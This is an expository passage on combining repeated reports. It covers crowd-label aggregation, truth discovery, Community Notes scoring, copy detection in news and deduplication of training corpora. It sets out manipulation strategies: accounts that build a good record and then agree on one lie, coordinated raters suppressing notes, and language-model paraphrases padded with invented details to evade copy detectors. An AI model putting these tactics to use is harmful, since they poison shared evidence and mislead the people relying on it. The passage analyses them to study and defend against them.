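Under this definition, whether a report is an epistemic Sybil depends on what the reader has already seen. It doesn't matter whether the report has a different author, different wording or an entirely new argument. Intent doesn't matter either, so an honest newspaper can produce an epistemic Sybil by reprinting an agency story. The reprint adds nothing for a reader who has already read the agency's story, though it is informative to one who hasn't.

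Bara proves that no rule can always recognise copied reports from their content alone. Suppose two sources, each right 65% of the time, both say yes. Confidence should be 0.65 if one copied the other and 0.775 if they were independent, but the reports look the same either way. A rule that uses only the reports must therefore give the same confidence in both cases, and will be off by at least 0.06 in one of them. Similar wording can still be a useful clue to copying, although independent witnesses may write nearly the same sentence and a copier can rephrase.

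Reports with a shared origin can still add to one another. Two people who read the same long document may notice different things, or one may correct the other's misreading. But their combined reports cannot contain more information about the question than the document does, however many people read it.

To measure this, Bara had a small language model read invented memos about company revenue. Each memo gave one figure directly and the others as percentages or growth rates, so the model had to do arithmetic to estimate the total. The memos themselves were slightly inaccurate. For each of 300 fictional companies, Bara combined 1 to 32 readings of the same memo and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time.

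When Bara treated the readings as independent, the range contained the truth 94% of the time with one reading but only 26% of the time with 32, because the range had become much narrower without becoming much more accurate. With 16 readings of 16 separate memos, the same method produced a range that contained the truth 93% of the time.

Allowing for the shared memo kept the figure between 85% and 94%. It still fell short because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. The errors in its readings of the same memo had a correlation of about 0.72. After Bara also allowed for this, the figure was 94% to 95%. With Bara's estimates, Clemen and Winkler's formula gives 32 readings of one memo the value of only about 1.2 readings of separate memos. These numbers come from one model and one artificial task, so other models and documents may give quite different correlations.

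A model's paraphrase of a report is not necessarily an epistemic Sybil, because the model may correct the report or add something from its training, and that could be new evidence about the question. A record showing that two reports have different origins does not prove that they are independent. Two surveys with no respondents in common may have sampled the same unrepresentative population, and two separate documents may rely on a third that neither mentions.

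## Judging the reliability of contributors

The odds calculations for agreeing sources take each source's reliability as given, for example 65%. Reliability is the probability that a source's report on a given kind of question is true. Someone combining answers from thousands of volunteers rarely knows how reliable any of them is, and has no answer key to check them against. Statisticians can still estimate reliability from the answers alone, but they have to make assumptions about how contributors' errors are related, and contributors who coordinate false answers can violate those assumptions.

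### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with errors in patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. Their method is still a standard way to combine crowdsourced labels. In outline, a program does the following:

1. It guesses the answer to each question, usually by majority vote.
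2. It treats those guesses as correct and works out how often each contributor matches them.
3. It works out the answers again, giving more weight to contributors who matched more often.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

In the simplest version, each contributor has a single reliability p, and their vote multiplies the odds of the answer they chose by p/(1 − p). The full version estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, since a doctor may often miss a disease but rarely report one that isn't there.

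Suppose five volunteers label ten photographs as showing a bee or a hoverfly. Anna and Ben are careful and get all ten right. Carla, Dev and Eli each get four wrong, including photo 10.

| Volunteer | Photos labelled wrongly | First estimate of reliability (%) | Second estimate (%) | Final estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | none | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Ben | none | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Carla | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 70 | 61 | 60 |
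| Dev | 4, 5, 6, 10 | 70 | 61 | 60 |
| Eli | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 70 | 61 | 60 |

The program has no access to the second column. It starts from the majority vote, which is right on the first nine photos and wrong on the tenth. Anna and Ben therefore match the majority on nine of the ten photos, and the others match it on seven.

On photo 10, Anna's and Ben's votes multiply the odds in favour of their answer by 9 × 9 = 81. The three opposing votes together divide them by (7/3)³, or about 12.7. The odds are now 6.4 to 1, so the program switches to Anna and Ben's answer. Under the second estimates, the odds rise to more than 700 to 1.

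The gain over majority voting can be large when most contributors are guessing. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analysed a crowd with a few perfect experts. By their result, if 100 of 10,000 people always know the answer to a yes-or-no question and the rest toss a coin, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. Given enough questions, the Dawid–Skene method identifies the experts and makes almost no errors.

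### How the estimates go wrong

Contributors count as reliable if they give the right answers, and answers count as right if reliable contributors give them. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes this circular reasoning as the general principle behind a family of methods for reconciling conflicting sources.

The circle has two consistent solutions. If the program reverses every yes-or-no answer and turns each reliability of 90% into 10%, the model fits the data exactly as well. A program that starts with all answers equally likely has trouble moving towards either solution, so *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) recommends starting from the majority vote. This assumes that the majority is usually right.

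Shared errors can make the method fail even when no one's accuracy changes. Suppose Carla, Dev and Eli still get four photos wrong each, but now they all miss the same four. The majority is wrong on those four photos, so the program first estimates the reliability of Carla, Dev and Eli at 100% and that of Anna and Ben at 60%. Repeating the steps doesn't change these estimates, so the program ranks the careless volunteers above the careful ones.

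Language models used as labellers can also make the same errors as one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge how pairs of sentences were related. The correct label was the one most often chosen by 100 people. The models' errors overlapped so much that the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Majority voting was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. The Dawid–Skene method and voting weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of that gap. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes such overlap to shared pretraining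 data, model designs and prompts.

A single reliability score can also mislead when contributors know different subjects. In another case that Gao and Zhou analyse, half the workers are 80% accurate on common questions and guess on rare ones, and the other half do the reverse. The Dawid–Skene method learns mostly from the common questions, so it gives the most weight to the workers who guess on rare ones, and it does worse on those questions than majority voting.

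Sources can also err in two ways, by omitting true facts and by stating false ones. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a site that names only one of a film's three actors, and another that names two of them plus one who wasn't in it. If omissions count as errors, both sites are right about two of the four names, an accuracy of 50%, but only the second states anything false. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate each source's rate of omissions and its rate of false statements separately.

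*Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) compared 12 algorithms and found that none consistently beat the others. In the paper's example, one of four sources gave the correct employers for all four researchers, but a well-known algorithm got only one of the four right.

### Scoring websites by the facts they state

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied the same circular reasoning to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They proposed scoring a site by the share of its factual statements that are true, rather than by how many other sites link to it. Using 16 programs, they extracted 2.8 billion simple facts, such as a person's nationality, from more than two billion pages.

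The extraction programs made many more mistakes than the sites did. In the team's example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five programs of varying quality read the pages and produce 12 extractions for each nationality, so counting extractions would make the two answers equally likely.

Dong and colleagues therefore estimated how reliable each program was as well as each site. In each round, their system estimates what every page really states, then which statements are true, then how accurate each site and each program is. A site with accuracy A adds the following to the score of a statement, where n is the number of possible wrong answers:

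vote = ln[nA/(1 − A)]

With A = 0.6 and n = 10, each page's vote is worth 2.7. The four American votes add up to 10.8 and the two Kenyan ones to 5.4, which gives a probability of 99.5% that the answer is American.

This corrects errors that many sites only appear to share because one program misread them all, but not errors that the sites actually share. The formula treats sites as independent, so if four sites had copied one false statement and two others had the truth, it would give the false statement the 99.5%. The researchers knew that some sites scrape others, but wrote that nobody had managed to run copy detection on billions of pages.

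"Knowledge-Based Trust: Estimating the Trustworthiness of Web Sources" scored 5.6 million websites on the estimated accuracy of their facts. A manual check of 100 sites with scores above 0.9 found 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of these ranked highly on PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy score. The score therefore provides information that popularity does not. However, 12 of the 100 sites scored well mainly on trivial facts, such as a Hindi film site repeatedly stating that its films were in Hindi. A high score based on such facts is weak evidence that the site's less obvious statements are true.

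When the team set the initial accuracy scores using Freebase, a public database of facts, instead of starting every site at 80%, the average squared error of the system's probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Part of that improvement may be circular too, because Freebase also supplied many of the answers used to grade the results.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, handles shared errors differently. Contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Meta's *Community Notes* describes the company's own version as requiring agreement from people who have disagreed in the past.

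X's program predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint, f_n. The program fits all these numbers to millions of past ratings without any data on people's politics, so the viewpoints come from who tends to agree with whom. To appear publicly, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass some further checks.

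In the example below, 90 raters have viewpoint +1 and 10 have viewpoint −1, and μ + i_u is 0.3 for everyone.

| | Average rating from the 90 | Average rating from the 10 | Overall average | i_n | f_n | Meets both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| Note B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.3 | 0.4 | no |

Note B has the higher average but fails because a viewpoint its supporters share explains much of their support. A thousand more high ratings from the larger camp would not help it.

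Agreement across the political divide serves as a proxy for independence because people with opposing biases are less likely to make the same mistake for the same reason. The proxy is imperfect because both sides may have read the same false story or believe the same popular myth about a nonpolitical subject. Raters also judge whether a note is helpful, which is not quite the same as whether it is true.

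The evidence on accuracy is nevertheless encouraging. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites one study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and another in which notes agreed with professional fact-checkers far more often than not. The 98% figure comes from a single subject with plenty of good medical evidence, so notes on breaking news may be less accurate.

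The system's main weakness is slowness. X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most of the post's eventual viewers have already seen it. Part of the delay comes from a safeguard in the fitting program, which pulls i_n towards zero when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that this is like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. A note whose ratings would otherwise give it an i_n of 0.5 therefore needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. Of about 530,000 notes that had failed only the i_n test, a third had good enough ratings but too few of them.

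The safeguard makes it harder for a few friends to get a note published, but larger groups can still distort what gets published. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 users. Some of these users rated ordinary notes honestly but marked down any note good enough to publish. When they made up about 12% of raters and did this consistently, the program published only unhelpful notes. The code includes a filter that removes raters who often disagree with the final outcome. It worked when there were few bad raters, but at around 12% they began to determine the outcome themselves.

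X has about 1.5 million raters, so 12% would be 180,000 accounts. TikTok's similar programme had about 80,000 contributors in July 2025, so the same share would be under 10,000. Truong and colleagues also found that a coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes from one side only. These findings come from simulations, and X has since added a second scoring model, so the thresholds on the live system may differ.

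### Answers that are more popular than expected

The methods so far need a history of answers or ratings. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method by which an informed minority can win on a single question. Each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

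One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% say yes and 35% say no, but people expect, on average, only 20% to say no. Because "no" is more common than people expected, the method selects it as the answer.

To see why this works, suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% would say yes if it were not. People know roughly how the vote would divide in each case, but not which case is real, so their average prediction will fall between 65% and 90%. Since Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual figure is 65%, which is below the prediction. The same reasoning applies whenever an answer would get more votes if it were true than if it were false.

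The researchers tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and the diagnosis of skin lesions. It made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting and 24% fewer than votes weighted by people's confidence. The proof assumes that people answer honestly and share a realistic picture of how others would vote in each case. Informed people must also realise that many others don't know what they know. The predictions are of little use on a question where hardly anyone has relevant knowledge. The method can't be applied directly to crawled text, because a web page doesn't come with a forecast of the claims on other pages.

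### Accounts that behave well and then lie together

Suppose a group of accounts answers 500 questions honestly over six months and gets 98% right, while ordinary volunteers are right 90% of the time. The accounts then all give the same false answer to one question, which eight ordinary volunteers answer correctly. The number of accounts needed for the false answer to win depends on the rule for combining answers.

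| Rule | Accounts needed to beat eight honest volunteers |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 9 |
| Knowledge-Based Trust, with ten possible wrong answers | 6 |
| Dawid–Skene, on a yes-or-no question | 5 |
| Surprisingly popular, if everyone predicts 10% for the false answer | 1 |

Under the Dawid–Skene method, each lying account multiplies the odds of the false answer by 49, while each honest volunteer divides them by only 9. Five lying accounts therefore outweigh eight volunteers by 6.6 to 1, and the program reports 87% confidence in the false answer. Because the accounts behaved well for months, the attack is easier than it would be under a simple vote. Knowledge-Based Trust fails in the same way if the accounts are websites. The attack then takes six websites instead of five only because the question has more possible answers, which gives every vote more weight.

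A single lie also lowers a long record only slightly. If a curator discovers the false answer and counts it against the accounts, each account's record falls from 490 out of 500 (98.0%) to 490 out of 501 (97.8%).

The surprisingly popular method does not use past records, so accounts that plan to lie gain nothing by waiting to build up a good record, but they don't need to. The method cannot distinguish a few people who know something unusual from a few who have agreed on a lie, because both groups give an answer that hardly anyone predicted.

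Community Notes can't go in the table because its result depends on viewpoints as well as numbers. Accounts that had spent months rating like members of opposing camps could make a false note look as if both camps supported it. Laprevotte cites work showing that accounts can manipulate the system by feigning this kind of agreement. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) also point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that, after adjusting for viewpoint, the code gives all raters equal influence on a note's quality. They propose giving better raters more weight, partly to resist manipulation. This should help against careless or disruptive raters, but a patient group could presumably earn the extra weight before attacking.

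Mixing in questions with known answers solves some of these problems. A few such questions would have exposed Carla, Dev and Eli when they all made the same four mistakes, and would show which of the two mirror-image solutions is right. They also catch people who lie often. If 5% of questions are hidden checks, an account that lies on 20 randomly chosen questions has a 64% chance of lying on at least one check.

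Testing contributors with questions whose answers are already known is much less effective against those who lie only once, about a subject they have chosen. They pass every test because they answer every other question honestly. Checking some answers after the program accepts them is more useful, especially answers that could cause harm if wrong, because these contributors can't avoid a check on the claim they wanted to plant.

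Limiting the weight given to a good record also helps. If no one can count as more than 90% reliable, five lying accounts lose to eight honest volunteers, and the attackers again need nine accounts. Anna and Ben would still win on photo 10, by 81 to 3.4. The limit wastes some of the knowledge of real experts, and it can't help once the liars outnumber the honest contributors on a question.

The five-to-eight split suggests that some of the contributors were not independent. On a yes-or-no question, one of the two groups must be entirely wrong. If all the contributors were independent, the chance that eight people with 90% reliability would all be wrong is one in 100 million, and the chance that five with 98% reliability would all be wrong is about one in 300 million. A lack of independence is far more likely than either, so a curator should look up the answer rather than accept the program's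 87%.

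## Telling copies from independent agreement

When five accounts contradict eight, a curator can be fairly sure that some of the accounts are not independent, but a single vote doesn't show which ones. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) describes how to find likely copiers by comparing sources' answers to many questions.

Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, compare detecting copied data to catching cheats in a multiple-choice quiz. Two students who give the same wrong answers are more likely to have copied than two who give the same right answers, since the latter may both have studied.

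### Five sources on five employers

In an example from Dong and colleagues, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Only source 1 is right about all five. Source 4 copied all its answers from source 3, and source 5 also copied from source 3 but introduced an error about Stonebraker.

| Researcher | Source 1 (all true) | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
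| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A simple vote is wrong about DeWitt, Carey and Halevy, because the two copies turn source 3's single vote into three. Without the copiers, the vote would be right about four researchers and tied on Carey.

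Counting matching answers is not enough to identify the copiers, because sources 1 and 2 work independently and still give the same answer for three of the five researchers. Those shared answers are all true, while sources 3, 4 and 5 share three false ones.

Suppose that a source answering independently is wrong with probability ε and that its errors are spread evenly over n possible wrong answers. A copier takes each answer from the other source with probability c and otherwise answers independently.

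| Answers from two sources | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other |
|---|---|---|
| Same true answer | (1 − ε)² | c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)² |
| Same false answer | ε²/n | cε + (1 − c)ε²/n |
| Different answers | D = 1 − (1 − ε)² − ε²/n | (1 − c)D |

With an error rate of ε = 0.2, n = 100 equally likely false answers and a copying rate of c = 0.8, two independent sources give the same true answer 64% of the time. A copier and its original do so 77% of the time, so each shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2. Independent sources give the same false answer 0.04% of the time, and a copier and its original do so 16% of the time, so each shared false answer multiplies the odds by about 400. Each disagreement divides the odds by five.

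Suppose two bookstores list the same ten books, and the initial chance that one copies the other is 20%. They agree on who wrote eight of the books and disagree on two. The chance of copying falls to 4% if all eight shared answers are true, but rises to 93% if one of them is false, even though the stores agree on the same number of books in both cases.

A shared error is much weaker evidence of copying when there are few ways to be wrong. On a yes-or-no question, n is 1, and a shared error multiplies the odds by only about four. Popular mistakes also weaken the evidence. If half of the people who get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer, as they might by naming Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania, sharing that error multiplies the odds by about eight instead of 400. Dong and colleagues offer a version of the method that allows for uneven errors, but it requires knowing or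 estimating how uneven they are.

### Counting part of a vote

A copier may still find some answers for itself, so Dong and colleagues discount its vote instead of throwing it away. They count the sources for an answer one at a time. Each vote is worth the probability that its source didn't copy the answer from any source already counted:

I = (1 − cP₁)(1 − cP₂)…

P₁, P₂ and so on are the probabilities of copying between this source and each earlier one. *Data Fusion* (2015), by the same researchers, calls I the "independent fraction" of the vote.

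Suppose three sources agree, with a 40% chance of copying between any two of them and c = 0.8. The first vote counts as 1, the second as 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68, and the third as 0.68², or 0.46. The total is 2.14 votes. An exact calculation over every possible pattern of copying gives 2.08, but the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of sources.

The method discounts copied answers whether or not the copier checked them, because both cases look the same in the data. It can therefore undervalue copiers who verify an answer before repeating it.

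The calculation is circular, because finding shared errors requires knowing which answers are false, and deciding which answers are false requires knowing who copied. Like the Dawid–Skene method, the program deals with this by repetition:

1. It gives every source the same accuracy and every answer the same probability of being true.
2. It estimates the probability of copying between each pair of sources.
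3. It scores each answer by adding up its votes, weighting each by the source's accuracy and independent fraction.
4. It recalculates each source's accuracy from those scores.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the accuracies settle or the answers start switching back and forth.

The program has to account for copying from the first round. If it started with a simple vote, it would treat source 3's errors as true, and the copiers would seem to share only true answers with source 3. Carla, Dev and Eli caused a similar error in the Dawid–Skene method when they all mislabelled the same four photographs.

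A version of the program that ignores accuracy at first puts the chance of copying at 87% between sources 1 and 2 and at 99% among sources 3, 4 and 5. Discounting the votes using these estimates corrects the answers for DeWitt and Halevy. With those corrections, the estimate for sources 1 and 2 falls to 18% in the second round, while the estimates for the real copiers stay at 97% or higher.

The program still gets Carey's employer wrong, because the three votes for BEA are worth 1.25 after the discount and the other two answers have one vote each. When the program also weights sources by accuracy, source 1 gains weight because it is right about the other researchers, and in the fourth round the program switches to the correct answer, UC Irvine. By the end it estimates source 1's accuracy at 97% and source 3's at 40%, close to their true scores of five out of five and two out of five.

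### The bookstore test

Dong and colleagues tested the method on computer science books listed on AbeBooks, a website that combines the catalogues of many bookstores. The data covered 877 stores, 1,263 books and 24,364 listings. A typical book had 19 listings, with about four different versions of its author list.

For 100 randomly chosen books, the researchers compared each method's answer with the names on the cover. An answer counted as right only if it listed every author, in the right order, with correctly spelled first and last names. Precision is the share of books a method got right.

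| Method | Precision |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 0.71 |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 0.79 |
| Votes discounted for copying | 0.83 |
| Both adjustments | 0.87 |
| Both, plus partial support from similar answers | 0.89 |

Discounting copies helped more than weighting by accuracy, but the difference was only four answers on 100 books. A larger comparison gives firmer support for using both adjustments. The researchers looked up all 143 books for which the simple vote and the combined method gave different answers. The combined method was right on 119 and the simple vote on 15.

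Being copied was also a poor sign of quality. When the researchers took a vote among only the ten stores that others seemed to copy most, precision fell to 0.58.

Of the 2,916 pairs of stores with at least ten books in common, the full method flagged 508 as likely copiers. The researchers checked the author lists but not whether those stores had copied. Most of the simple vote's errors were missing authors, and several stores could easily have shortened a long list in the same way without seeing one another's catalogues. Treating such stores as copiers would improve the answers even if they hadn't copied, so the higher precision does not prove that all 508 pairs were copying.

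### Flight times and share prices

In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015), Li, Dong and colleagues applied the method to 38 websites with flight information and 55 with stock market data. The researchers already knew about some of the copying because some sites did it openly, for instance by displaying a partner's logo or sending queries to its search page.

| Method | Flights, answers right (%) | Stocks, answers right (%) |
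|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 86.4 | 90.8 |
| Simple vote without known copiers | 92.7 | 92.3 |
| Program detects copying and estimates accuracy | 94.3 | 89.2 |
| Program is given known copiers and measured accuracies | 96.0 | 95.8 |

The program worked well for flights, where several groups of sites shared bad data. One group of four sites was right only 53% of the time. For stocks, the program did worse than a simple vote because it treated a figure that was slightly off as completely false, so sites with the same nearly correct figure looked like copiers. The bottom row shows that discounting copies also helps with stocks when the program has the right information, so the problem was in detecting the copies.

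The largest group of stock sites was also harder to detect because it had few errors to share. Its eleven sites took their data from one company, Financial Content, and were right 92% of the time. Li and colleagues say in their survey of truth discovery that looking for shared errors becomes ineffective when sources copy from a good source. Shared true answers can be very weak evidence of copying. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), one shared false answer about a state capital multiplies the odds of copying by about 49, but for another pair of sources, each shared true answer raises them by only 1%.

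Failing to detect this kind of copying does little harm on most questions, since the copied answer is usually right. But it makes the program's confidence too high, and when the original is wrong, the program counts all eleven sites as independent support for the error.

A program that checks each source only once can also mistake shared out-of-date answers for copying. Two websites that are slow to update may independently list a researcher's previous employer. Berti-Equille and colleagues suggest comparing when sources change their answers. If one site repeatedly makes the same unusual changes shortly after another, it is probably copying that site. A site that copies in occasional batches would be harder to spot.

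### Groups that share only one lie

Dong and colleagues also simulated falsifiers, sources that all give the same false answer to a chosen question. The simulation included 25 other sources, only five of which were independent. When the falsifiers copied one another on everything, even 1,000 of them could not change any answer.

Falsifiers whose other answers looked more independent did much better. Six were enough when the members copied only half of their remaining answers, and four were enough when they copied 80% of them from a member that was always right on other questions. However, this last kind of group needed more than 700 members to change five answers.

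The difference comes from the number of shared errors. A group that lies once shares only one error, and the program can count it as an error only after accepting a different answer as true. Five shared lies leave much more evidence. Copy detection is therefore a much better defence against groups that repeatedly lie together than against accounts that behave well for months and then agree on one falsehood.

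### How much news is copied

The method needs sources that answer many of the same questions. News articles often don't, because a claim may concern an event from yesterday and appear on a site with little history. But articles contain much more text than database entries, so a program can compare their wording.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) measured copying in the news for *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, a study of how language models judge repeated reports. They randomly sampled 200,000 English articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. A program split the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping five-word sequences, then looked for pairs of articles from different outlets with a Jaccard similarity of at least about 0.6. Jaccard similarity is the number of sequences that two articles share, divided by the number of different sequences in the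 two combined. If each article has 300 sequences and they share 225, the similarity is 225/375, or 0.6.

The program linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9%, to a near-copy at another outlet. Most groups of near-copies covered two outlets, but 165 covered 11 to 50. The researchers consider 18.9% a lower bound because their sample included only about 28% of the articles in the collection, so many copies had no matching article in the sample.

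They also had an AI assistant label 150 of the linked pairs by the reason for the match.

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news agency story | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner sharing an article | 40 |
| Other licensed content, such as columns | 22 |
| Same press release or statement | 8 |
| Article republished by an aggregator | 1 |
| False match, such as identical login pages | 27 |

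About half of the genuine cases came from shared ownership or licensed content, so looking only for agency credits would miss many copies. As a check, two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs, 70 of them linked, without seeing the assistant's labels or each other's. They always agreed on whether one article depended on the other or on a common source, but not always on the reason.

All 27 false matches came from standard text that many pages share. When the researchers removed lines that occurred in at least 20 articles, 97% of the remaining matches in the labelled sample were genuine. The overall share of linked articles stayed at 18.9%, so the false matches don't undermine the claim that this figure is a lower bound.

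### Reworded articles

Metales and colleagues made edited copies of 200 articles to find out what the program would miss. They removed the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text, as a newspaper might when reprinting an agency story. The program still matched 92% of the copies to the originals.

They then had the language model phi4 paraphrase the same articles while keeping every fact, name and number. The program matched none of these rewrites, nor any by Llama 3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The typical similarity between original and rewrite was about 0.05. Matching text therefore finds a copied article only if much of the wording survives.

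Since names and numbers usually survive a rewrite, the researchers built a second detector around them. Software lists the named entities in each article (people, organisations, places, dates, amounts and so on), along with any quotations. The later article's novelty score is the share of its items that don't appear in the earlier one:

novelty = items only in the later article / all items in the later article

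If an article about a protest march has ten such items and eight are already in the agency's story, its novelty score is 0.2. The program treats any article that scores below 0.4 as a copy. An independent reporter would probably have spoken to different people and collected other figures, so their article should score higher.

| Later article | Flagged as a copy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewritten by phi4 | 91 |
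| Rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.2 | 81 |
| Rewritten by phi4 with invented details | 74 |
| Written by journalists from the same source as the earlier article | 17 |
| Independent report of the same event | 1 |

The bottom two rows come from 63 and 100 pairs of real articles that two of the researchers labelled without seeing the scores. Journalists who start from an agency story or press release usually add names and figures of their own, which makes their articles look independent. Their typical novelty was 0.57, fairly close to the 0.68 for independent reports. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 would catch 30% of the articles from a shared source instead of 17%, but would also flag 5% of independent reports instead of 1%.

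The low detection rate is partly justified, because a journalist who adds a new witness to an agency story has added some evidence. But that evidence may not bear on every claim in the story. If the estimate of 4,000 marchers came from the agency, an interview with a shopkeeper doesn't confirm it. The novelty score covers the whole article, so it can't separate the claims the journalist checked from those copied from the agency.

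The score also doesn't distinguish agreement from contradiction. A report that the minister confirmed the payment and a report that the minister denied it may contain the same names and amounts, so the program could label a correction as a copy.

The program treats new names as evidence of new reporting and doesn't check whether a new witness exists, so invented details can make a copied article look independent. When phi4 added three or four made-up names, numbers, places or quotations to each article, the detection rate fell from 91% to 74%. Using entities without quotations worked slightly better on these rewrites, because the program had counted invented quotations as new information.

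Other measures of similarity did not solve the problem. When measured with embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, independent reports of an event were about as similar to the original as rewrites were. A much simpler comparison of word frequencies separated the rewrites from the 100 independent reports about as well as novelty did. The original five-word comparison was the most useful for articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because some of them kept long passages from it. A practical system would probably need both detectors.

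A detector that catches most copies can still leave a claim with several apparent sources. If each of ten rewrites has a 9% chance of escaping detection, and the chances are independent, at least one will escape 61% of the time. Metales and colleagues generated ten rewrites of each of 20 articles and found a lower rate. At least one copy escaped in 15% of the groups, or 50% when the rewrites included invented details. The misses were concentrated in a few groups, which suggests that some articles are much harder to match than others. The test used only 20 articles and one model, so it doesn't show how well other attackers would do.

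Neither detector catches collusion, because colluding sources agree on a claim without copying each other's articles. In one test, the researchers inserted claims into pairs of real articles that had reported the same event independently. The program wrongly merged 1.2% of the reports carrying true claims and merged 1.0% of those carrying a coordinated lie, so it could not usefully distinguish collusion from honest agreement.

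The researchers suggest also using agency credits, records of who owns each outlet, publication times and shared mistakes. These would help identify articles that journalists have rewritten from a common source. Colluding sources can have different owners and no credit in common, so these records may not expose them either.

### Duplicate removal answers a different question

Developers remove duplicates from a training corpus mainly to avoid training on the same text repeatedly, so they usually discard how many near-copies there were and which sites carried them. Someone weighing a claim needs that information to work out how many origins the claim has.

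Some developers now record how many near-copies a document has and use that number to decide how often to repeat it in training. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes repeating a document three times if it has two to five near-copies and ten times if it has more than 1,000. It calls duplication "only an indirect indicator of quality". Under this scheme, the model trains five times on a news agency story that 60 sites reprinted, although the reprints provide no more evidence for the story than one copy does.

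A high number of copies may not even be a sign of good text. *FineWeb2* (2025), on a corpus in more than 1,000 languages, reports that in most of the languages checked, quality filters removed an unusually large share of both the text that never repeated and the text that repeated most. It therefore gives extra weight mainly to text from groups of duplicates whose sizes pass the filters most often. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a corpus of European Portuguese, limits the extra weight for very large groups because they tend to be spam or standard page text. Neither scheme counts separate origins. FineWeb2 combines 96 Common Crawl archives, so a large group may also include one page that the crawler saved many times.

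Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, treat duplication as agreement. They combine several web corpora and keep the documents that appear in at least two of them, on the grounds that passing each corpus's filters is independent evidence of quality. A model trained on the Arabic documents they selected scored 0.161 on a set of language tests, compared with 0.154 for a model trained on the best single corpus.

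The result suggests that the selected text is useful for training, but the votes are not really independent. CulturaX's developers built it partly from mC4, the multilingual version of C4. Much of the overlap between C4 and CulturaX, more than nine billion Arabic tokens, is therefore probably copying, although Alrashed and Orabona describe it as the choice of two independent teams. Many of the corpora also start from Common Crawl and use similar filters. Even fully independent votes would be about the text's quality rather than its truth.

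Grouping articles by event has the opposite problem for anyone weighing evidence. It would put two reporters' separate counts of a march in the same group as ten reprints of one count, and keeping only one article from the group would discard a real confirmation. Metales and colleagues instead ask whether a later report adds information or repeats an earlier one. Answering that requires keeping all the reports, at least until someone has compared them. The software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* has an option to keep every near-copy and label it with its group.

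## Claims that are cited back to themselves

Deciding whether one report repeats another requires knowing which came first, and circular sourcing hides that order. Someone publishes a claim without a source, an outlet repeats it without saying where it came from, and the original publication then cites the outlet as proof. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named the process "citogenesis" in 2011.

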